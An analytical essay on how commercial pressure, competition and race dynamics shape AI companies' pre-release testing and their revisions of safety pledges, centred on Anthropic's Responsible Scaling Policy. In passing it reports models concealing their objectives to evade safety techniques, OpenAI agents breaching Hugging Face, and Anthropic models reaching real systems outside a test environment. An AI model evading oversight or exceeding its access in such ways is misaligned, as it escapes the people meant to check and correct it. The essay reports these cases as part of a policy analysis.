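### Commercial reasons to test more

Large customers can leave if a model is unreliable. Two business clients bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). If each accounts for half of that, losing one would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion a quarter at its revenue level in the third quarter of 2026. That risk could easily justify a few more weeks of testing.

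An AI company is also one of the heaviest users of its own models. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly performs its research, including safety research. An undetected fault in a model could introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or into the next model it trains. The company would be among the first harmed, so it has a strong reason to want such faults found.

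Withdrawing a model after its release is expensive too. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant cost. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so withdrawing its newest models could eliminate most of its revenue.

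Anthropic has already had to disable models once, although not because of a fault. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. But a company that earns so much from new models also loses a great deal by releasing them late, so the same revenue gives it a reason to test quickly as well as carefully.

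Lawsuits add to the pressure, and the shortage of insurance can strengthen it. A company that can't insure itself has to pay for moderate damage with its own money, so it has more reason to prevent such damage, at least up to the point of bankruptcy. Reputation gives only partial protection. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can reduce trust in AI and slow its adoption. But when one company's accident makes people distrust all AI products, its rivals bear part of the loss, which is also an external harm.

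The earlier formula can include these commercial losses. Let *R* be what the company could expect to lose through departing customers, a withdrawn model and a damaged reputation if it did no testing, and assume that testing reduces this loss at the same rate as the harm. Its best testing time becomes

*t* = (1/*b*)·ln(*b*(*sH* + *R*)/*c*).

With the same invented numbers as before, an *R* of $300 million raises the company's testing time from 32 days to about 51. At $800 million it reaches 64 days, which is as long as the public would want, so commercial incentives can in principle close the whole gap. Above $800 million, the company would test for longer than the public needs if most of its loss came from customers moving to a rival, because the public loses very little when they switch.

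Whether they do so in practice depends on the danger. If Claude writes faulty code for a bank, the bank is likely to notice and knows whom to blame, but if a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, no customer's product stops working. *R* is therefore large for errors that customers notice and small for many kinds of misuse, so a company may test thoroughly for those errors and only lightly for that misuse. If both sets of tests run at the same time, the weeks spent on reliability give the people testing for misuse more time without delaying the release. Testing lightly for misuse then saves the company only staff time and computing power.

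Companies sometimes spend money to protect strangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most of the potential victims had no business with these companies, so the prospect of paying compensation or losing sales probably doesn't fully explain the safeguards. Fear of regulation, public attention and the values of the staff may also have contributed.

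Anthropic's delay in training a new model is weaker evidence of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company used the time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. A stolen model could be very dangerous to the public, but theft would also hand a competitor some of Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company had a strong reason of its own to wait.

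### Customers who object to safety measures

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, is useful evidence because investors can sue a company that misleads them. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic acknowledges in it that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. Press accounts of the prospectus give more examples of Anthropic losing customers because of safety than gaining them, partly because companies use the risk section to list what might go wrong. That section is therefore a poor guide to how many customers chose Claude for its safety.

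The most detailed example is a data retention rule that Anthropic announced when it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The company would keep customers' prompts and the models' answers for 30 days to check for misuse. Business customers disliked the rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic named the rule as a risk to its success, especially if rivals offered to keep no data. OpenAI announced such an offer in August, and less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on an alternative.

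Anthropic began introducing the new system in November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it on their own servers. Anthropic's automated checks look for signs of cyberattacks and alert both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot read the data. The system may prove almost as good at catching misuse and much better for privacy, in which case competition will have led to a better safeguard. It could also be weaker, because Anthropic's staff can no longer examine suspicious conversations.

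The conflict fits the definition of external harm well. The original rule required customers to leave confidential material with Anthropic, but much of the benefit went to other people, such as possible victims of a cyberattack. Customers could therefore reasonably object to the rule even if it was good for society.

It is much harder to say how many customers left because of the data rule. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, down from 145% in the second. Mowshowitz mentions the rule as one reason for the company's difficulties, but also says that people disliked several versions of its Opus model and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes using the revenue figures alone.

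The US government is a clearer case of a lost customer. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. But the government objected to a limit on how it could use the model, so the case is weak evidence of whether customers would punish a company for testing its models more thoroughly.

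### Whether buyers can recognise a safer model

Customers can reward deeper testing only if they can recognise it and are willing to pay for it. There is little direct evidence on either point. Many customers do pay extra for some models. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of all spending on Vercel in August, even though open models handled most of the text traffic. One of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. But customers may be paying for Claude's greater ability, its reliability or its safety, and the spending figures don't separate these reasons. A study could measure willingness to pay for testing more directly by offering buyers two equally capable models, telling them that one had been tested more deeply, and seeing how much more they would pay for it.

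Business customers noticed the data rule immediately because it affected their own files. They would find it much harder to notice that a company had tested for 32 days instead of 64, since a rare fault may not appear in their work for months. They also depend on the company's account of its tests, and even the company may not know how safe its model is. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

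If buyers can't tell how long a model was tested, the company that tests for 64 days has to charge the same as the one that tests for 32, and it loses a month of sales. Better information would help most with faults that affect the buyers themselves. A bank that could compare test results would probably pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes in its code, but it would have much less reason to pay for tests that protect a hospital it has never dealt with.

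## How the cost of delay shortens testing

The cost of delay is what a company loses in revenue or market position for each day it delays a release. In the earlier example it was $2 million a day, and the company tested for 32 days. If it rises to $5 million and nothing else changes, the company's best testing time falls to 14 days, and the expected harm at release rises from $200 million to $500 million. At $10 million the company doesn't test at all, because even the first day of testing would save it no more than the delay costs.

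Each doubling of the daily cost of delay shortens testing by about 14 days, however dangerous the model is. A company that planned 100 days of testing would still have about 86, but one that planned two weeks would have almost none.

AI companies don't publish their cost of delay, but OpenAI's can be roughly guessed from its sales. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites unnamed people who told the Financial Times that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen 35% since the start of July, to more than $40 billion, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. That increase is worth about $28 million a day. Some of the increase would have come without the new model, and serving the extra customers costs money, so a day's delay probably cost less than this, unless customers who left during the delay never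 came back. At $28 million a day, the company in the example would test for 32 days only if the untested model's expected harm were $14 billion instead of $1 billion.

### Rivals and short product lives

Delay is expensive when customers can easily buy from someone else. Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* adds that many pay only for the amount of text or code the model processes, so Anthropic's revenue falls as soon as they use a rival's model instead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through those three companies, and that they could favour their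 own models.

Falling prices add to the cost of delay. Yeni Şafak, citing data from the research firm Morningstar, reports that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. At that rate the price halves about every four months, and a model released a month late enters a market where the average price is about 15% lower. The best models probably lose value more slowly than this average, which includes many cheap ones. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July.

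TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that a typical model's use on Vercel, a platform for software developers, peaks within four weeks of launch. Vercel estimates that models have a half-life of about six weeks. Suppose a model's sales would start at their peak and halve every six weeks as newer models arrive, and that releasing it late doesn't postpone this decline. A two-week delay would then lose the company about a fifth of what the model would have earned, and a four-week delay would lose it more than a third.

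That calculation exaggerates the loss for most companies. Developers on Vercel can switch models by changing a setting, but switching is much harder for a bank that has built a model into its own systems. Even on Vercel, about a fifth of teams still used Claude Haiku 4.5 when it was roughly a year old. A customer who moves from an old Claude model to a newer one is also still Anthropic's customer. The Indian Express reports that customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, counting those who left. If the older model keeps customers satisfied until the new one is ready, a delay costs much less.

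Still, most of Anthropic's money seems to come from new models. Yeni Şafak reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. Data from Ramp, which estimates AI spending from the bills of 70,000 businesses, partly support this. Willison lists Ramp's figures for ten Claude models in July 2026. Seven models released since February accounted for 60% of spending on Anthropic, and three from 2025 accounted for 3%. The list doesn't cover the other 37%, so the share of new models was between 60% and 97%. This makes the 80% figure plausible but doesn't confirm it.

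### Computing contracts and the share sale

AI companies rent much of their computing power years in advance, before they know how much their customers will use. Muppidi and Hirsch put Anthropic's contracts at up to $807 billion. Anthropic can cancel some of these, including a SpaceX lease that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But it owes at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft even if it leaves the computers idle.

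Anthropic owes this money no matter when it releases a model, so the debt is not in itself a reason to hurry. But a fixed contract makes delay more expensive, because the company can't save money by renting fewer computers while it waits. Suppose each day of delay loses a company $3 million in revenue. If it rents computers by the hour, it might save $1 million a day by not running the new model, so each day of delay costs $2 million and it tests for 32 days. If it has already committed to pay for the computers, each day costs the full $3 million and it tests for 24 days. The effect is smaller if the company can use the spare computers for research or for its older models.

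Large commitments also make slow growth more dangerous. The $417 billion that Anthropic has firmly committed would come to about $114 million a day if spread evenly over ten years, while its revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic isn't short of money for now. Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and it had well over $100 billion in reserve.

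A coming share sale can raise the cost of delay because investors pay for expected growth. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after it disclosed some of its finances, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). At $1.5 trillion, the company was worth about 22 times its annualised revenue, so a delay that permanently cost it $100 million a year in sales could cost its owners about $2.2 billion. They would lose far less if the delay only moved those sales to a later month. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that AI companies have to keep offering better models to justify such valuations.

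There is little direct evidence that going public has shortened tests. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that within a fortnight in May and June 2026 both companies published warnings about AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. But both were already releasing new models every few months, so the timing doesn't show that plans to go public brought the releases forward.

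New shareholders also have little power to demand speed. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and that a trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. And a share sale can make a company more cautious, because an accident just before the sale could badly lower the price. When safety warnings alarmed investors in September, Hindustan Times suggested that a deep fall in AI shares might make Anthropic reconsider whether to list.

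### Revenue that moves to a rival

When an AI developer delays a release, much of what it loses goes to rivals and is not lost to society. Suppose a software firm would pay $100 a month for the developer's new model and get $150 of value from it. Because the release is late, the firm pays $100 a month for a rival's model that is worth $140 to it. The developer loses $100 a month in revenue and the rival gains $100. If the two models have the same running costs, society loses only the $10 of monthly value that the software firm goes without.

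Competition can therefore lead a company to test for less time even when delay is no worse for the public. If rivals raise the company's cost of delay from $2 million to $5 million a day purely by taking its customers, the company cuts its testing to 14 days, while the public still wants 64 days. If the extra $3 million a day came instead from benefits the public loses during the delay, such as faster medical research, the public would also want less testing, about 46 days.

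This reasoning depends on the rival's model being about as safe as the delayed one. If customers move to a less careful company, a delay could increase the total harm. A careful company would then have a public-spirited reason to release sooner, but every company can believe it is the careful one.

### Racing with an unsafe model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would give up to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

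A team gets a value of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The paper calls *e* enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake the others by cutting safety, but when μ is large, skill usually decides the race.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all have chosen the same safety level *q*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *qe* to it, so it gains *qe*ε/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal at

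*q* = μ/(*en*).

At this point no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, so the teams are in a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Teams could reach this point gradually, each giving up a little safety in response to the others.

Information makes the race more dangerous. When teams know their own capability, the weak ones take greater risks because they are probably behind. When all capabilities are public, the leader gives up enough safety to keep the second team from overtaking it, so a close race is especially dangerous. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

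| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but if teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, the probability of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

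AI companies follow each other closely, and they learn a lot from published test scores and from trying each other's products. Even rumours can influence their work. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI set an internal model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved it, though this experiment didn't necessarily make anything less safe.

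The assumption of a single race with one winner fits AI companies less well. Yeni Şafak notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long, and the companies that fall behind keep selling. A lower *e* can represent this. With five teams, μ = 1 and no information, the probability of disaster is 80% at *e* = 1 but zero at *e* = 0.2.

In Tsoy's model of AI providers and the firms that build on them, by contrast, competition between providers doesn't change safety spending, because no provider gains by releasing first. Whether competition weakens safety therefore depends on how much releasing first is worth. The sales figures suggest that a lead of a few weeks earns an AI company significant money but doesn't secure the market permanently, so the real effect probably lies between the two models' predictions.

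### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

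The testing example can produce this result. Suppose two companies can each test for 32 or 14 days. Each day of testing costs a company $2 million, and if one releases first, it takes $3 million a day from the other until the other releases too. The table shows the total cost to one company, including its share of the harm.

| | Rival tests for 32 days | Rival tests for 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for 32 days | $104m | $158m |
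| Company tests for 14 days | $73m | $127m |

The company saves $31 million by testing for 14 days, whatever its rival does. The rival has the same incentive. But if both test for 14 days, each pays $23 million more than if both had tested for 32, and the public faces far more harm from both models.

Real companies have more ways to cooperate than the prisoners do. They release models every few months, so each can respond to the other's haste or restraint with its next one. They can also talk, although competition law limits what they can agree. Hindustan Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the US government for a legal waiver for such talks. But many more than two companies are competing, and American companies and officials fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone.

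Some companies may also be willing to slow down if they are sure that their rivals will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Reliable inspections might be enough to solve it, because no company wants to cheat once it trusts the others to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would cheat even if it knew its rival was being careful, so an agreement also needs penalties. The petition is consistent with either game. So is Anthropic's prospectus, which Mowshowitz interprets to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

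A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and may lose customers to them. Hindustan Times argues that a slowdown across the industry, by contrast, would hardly affect Anthropic's revenue, since its models are already intelligent enough for most business customers. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought it important to slow down, they should do so themselves. That would be a fair answer if slowing down alone did them little commercial harm.

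The petition is good evidence that many employees feel competitive pressure, and some of them observe release decisions directly. It is weaker evidence that competition prevents every company from testing for longer. It calls for slower development, which is different from longer tests before a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, and the claim that no company can slow down alone also gives each one an excuse not to.

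### How long testers have had

*OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (TechBriefly, 2025) summarises the best-known report of shorter tests, which appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. Eight OpenAI employees and outside testers said they now had only days for tests that would normally take several months. They had six months to test GPT-4 and discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months. They expected less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. They blamed OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek.

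Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. He didn't dispute the dates, only what they imply about the testing. Automated tests can do more in a few days than they could in 2023, as Apollo's 30,000 runs with Astra show. But if the GPT-4 testers needed two months to find something important, a test of a few days would probably have missed it, unless better tools would have found it sooner.

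In July 2026, unnamed evaluators told Axios that they had far less time for testing than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought the windows were short because companies grant access voluntarily. If he is right, companies' control over access helps explain the short windows, along with the cost of delay.

| Model | Testers | Time with the model | Source of the figure |
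|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI staff or outside testers | Six months | Unnamed people, via TechBriefly |
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 outside red teamers | Several months | OpenAI |
| o3 (2025) | OpenAI staff or outside testers | Less than a week | Unnamed people, via TechBriefly |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (2025) | Outside evaluators | About a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Unnamed models (2026) | Some outside evaluators | Days in some cases | Unnamed people, via Axios |
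| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | Three days | OpenAI's system card |

Half of these figures come only from unnamed people. Without those figures, testing time still falls from several months in 2024 to three days in 2026. But the figures cover different kinds of work. More than 100 people looking for new ways to make a model fail need longer than one organisation running a test it has already prepared. Companies also release models more often than they did in 2023, and many are improved versions of models already tested. Having the same team test each new model from one company in the same way would give a much better comparison.

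The three better-documented figures are for outside testers, and a company's own staff may have started earlier or continued longer. Even so, the testing windows for Claude and Astra are well below the 20 business days in the European Union's Code of Practice.

### The delays of 2026

AI companies also accepted expensive delays during 2026. Altman said the breach of Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, and the company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month. Four of its models had also reached real computer systems outside a test because someone left the test environment connected to the internet. These sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier environments in which its models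 learn by trial and error.

Most of these decisions slowed training but did not lengthen the tests before a release, and one stopped some tests. The clearest case of a company putting safety before a release is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which could have cost it a good deal. But customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. A company loses less by withholding one model when it has another on sale and a third nearly ready.

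OpenAI also postponed its share sale. Altman said in September that, with everything happening on safety, it was a bad moment to go public. But Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already indicated it probably wouldn't be ready before 2027, and Yeni Şafak reports that it wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first. The sale might have happened in 2027 anyway, so the postponement is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety, though it does remove one source of pressure for a few months.

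All of this is consistent with the premise that testing loses a company money or market position. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A company will accept a delay when it has more to lose by going ahead, and a public incident can make the possible loss look much larger. In the example, a company that loses $5 million for each day of delay tests for 14 days. If an incident convinces its managers that releasing without tests would also put $300 million of business at risk, its best testing time goes back up to 32 days, although each day of delay still costs $5 million.

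The cost of delay may have fallen as well. If several companies slow down at once, none loses many customers to the others. In September 2026 the leaders of four of the largest AI companies agreed that they needed to slow development. The evidence that safety can outweigh the cost of delay would be stronger if a company had delayed a release at great expense without a recent incident or outside pressure. Anthropic's training delay comes closest, but it protected the company's own property from theft.

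OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after it discovered that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and Apollo had three days to test the model. If the incidents had made longer tests worthwhile, outside evaluators might have had more time. However, OpenAI's own staff may have tested for much longer than they used to. The agreements OpenAI signed in November could also give outsiders more time, because assessors can now start work on a model before it is finished.

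## Safety promises that the company can rewrite

A company that expects pressure to release early can promise to resist it. AI companies make such promises in their safety frameworks, but a promise helps only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive.

A commitment is binding if a company can't break or change it without facing consequences it would rather avoid. If a company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay damages. Apart from a few recent legal duties, no court enforces a safety framework, so the consequences have to come from elsewhere, such as customers or employees who leave, or a board that refuses its consent.

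How much a safety commitment binds a company also depends on its wording. A company that says it will not release a model until certain safeguards are in place has made a promise. If it adds that it may go ahead once a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the promise depends on what the rival does. If it says only that it aims to have the safeguards by next summer, it has stated a goal, which it can miss without breaking a promise.

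The invented testing example shows how large the penalty for breaking a promise must be. Suppose delay costs the company $2 million a day and its own best plan is to test for 32 days, but it promises the 64 days that the public wants. Keeping the promise leaves it about $32 million worse off than its own best plan, so it keeps its word if breaking it would cost $100 million in lost trust. But if competition raises the cost of delay to $5 million a day, the company's best plan becomes 14 days of testing. Keeping the promise now leaves it about $160 million worse off than that plan, so a $100 million penalty is too small to make it keep its word.

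The company can also rewrite a safety promise before it has to break it. This usually harms the company less than breaking it would, because the company can explain its reasons and nobody can show that it broke its word.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Under that commitment, Anthropic would stop making its models more powerful or delay their release if they became more capable than its safety procedures could handle.

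The pledge was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if tests could not show that the model was far enough below it.

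However, the policy always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still believed the pledge was unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

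Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer included the pledge.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to hold a model back | Whenever it lacks safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Only for "highly capable" models, and only if it clearly leads or all close rivals have strong safety measures |
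| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Protection against theft by governments | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Written case that risks from a model's own aims are acceptable | Required once a model can do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Recommended for the whole industry |
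| Overall reports on risk | None required | Every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to start unusually ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic reported in April that it had done so.

The promises that remain apply when waiting would hurt Anthropic's business least. A company with a clear lead can wait without losing many customers, and a company whose rivals are all careful can expect them to be slow as well. Anthropic has made no promise to wait when a careless rival is close behind, which is when delay would hurt its business most. Either promise applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it can carry on when it is unsure what they are doing.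 According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, and it now starts with weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

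Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

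In the policy itself, Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

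The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards. It now intends to report the risk and may continue, and only its argument about rivals justifies that change. Uncertain tests are a reason to improve the tests and, if anything, to be more cautious. The impossibility of some safeguards is a better reason to drop the pledge, because nobody benefits from a promise that a company can't keep, but it doesn't justify continuing without those safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, then, competition led it to weaken a safety promise, though this doesn't show that it did so for profit.

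Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it withdrew the pledge, less than two weeks after closing a $30 billion funding round. The Tech Trenches writer, a critic of the company, admits that he can't show the money led to the withdrawal. Almost everything about Anthropic grew between 2023 and 2026, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

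Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to. It first added a statement to this effect in April and called it a clarification. Anthropic may be sincere, but it could strongly consider a pause, go ahead anyway, and still have kept its word.

Other revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped promising to show the full reports to all staff with regular security clearance and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

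### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for careless rivals in their safety policies. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework (2025), OpenAI says it may lower its safeguards in an area of risk if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards could prevent less harm.

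Google DeepMind's wording is broader because it doesn't depend on any particular release. In the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework (2025), the company says its decision to adopt the protective measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It reasons that some measures do society little good unless every developer of equally capable models adopts them.

These arguments work best for deliberate misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model that is just as good and as easy to use, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing. The arguments fail for accidents, because an accident at one company doesn't make an accident at another less likely. If two companies each have a 1% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2%. A company that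 relaxes its precautions because its rival has none adds to the total risk.

The company that wants to use the clause also decides whether the conditions for using it are met. OpenAI has promised to announce any change, so outsiders can criticise the decision, but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

### The July 2026 index and other counts

In July 2026 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

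The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and described this as "moving the goalposts".

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its panel included prominent researchers who share this concern, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Reviewers with other views might have given higher grades. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and three of the four failed, so their low grades may partly reflect silence rather than worse conduct. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download and modify their models, because customers can add their own safety controls.

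The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. For Anthropic, the comparison supports the finding. METR's December 2025 count lists all four companies among those with conditions for halting development, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had their clauses about competitors by then. The exact wording therefore matters, because the number of frameworks that mention a halt can stay the same while the promises become weaker.

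It is hard to count how many promises companies have kept. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was about half. But the scores rely on public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publishing proof would lose points.

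Anthropic has also reviewed its own compliance, and in October 2024 it listed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of its policy. Some of its evaluations, for instance, had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders cannot tell whether the list was complete.

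### Who can overrule whom

Some AI companies have unusual structures that are supposed to stop investors from putting profit before safety. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to consider more than its shareholders' profits. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for neglecting that duty. Outsiders, such as a hospital that suffers a cyberattack, can't use it to demand longer tests.

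Investors who bought Anthropic's shares on the stock market can't outvote its founders. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* explains that the founders hold a majority of the votes through a single share, which all seven control jointly. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders still at the company falls below three.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. According to the Los Angeles Times column, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to act against them.

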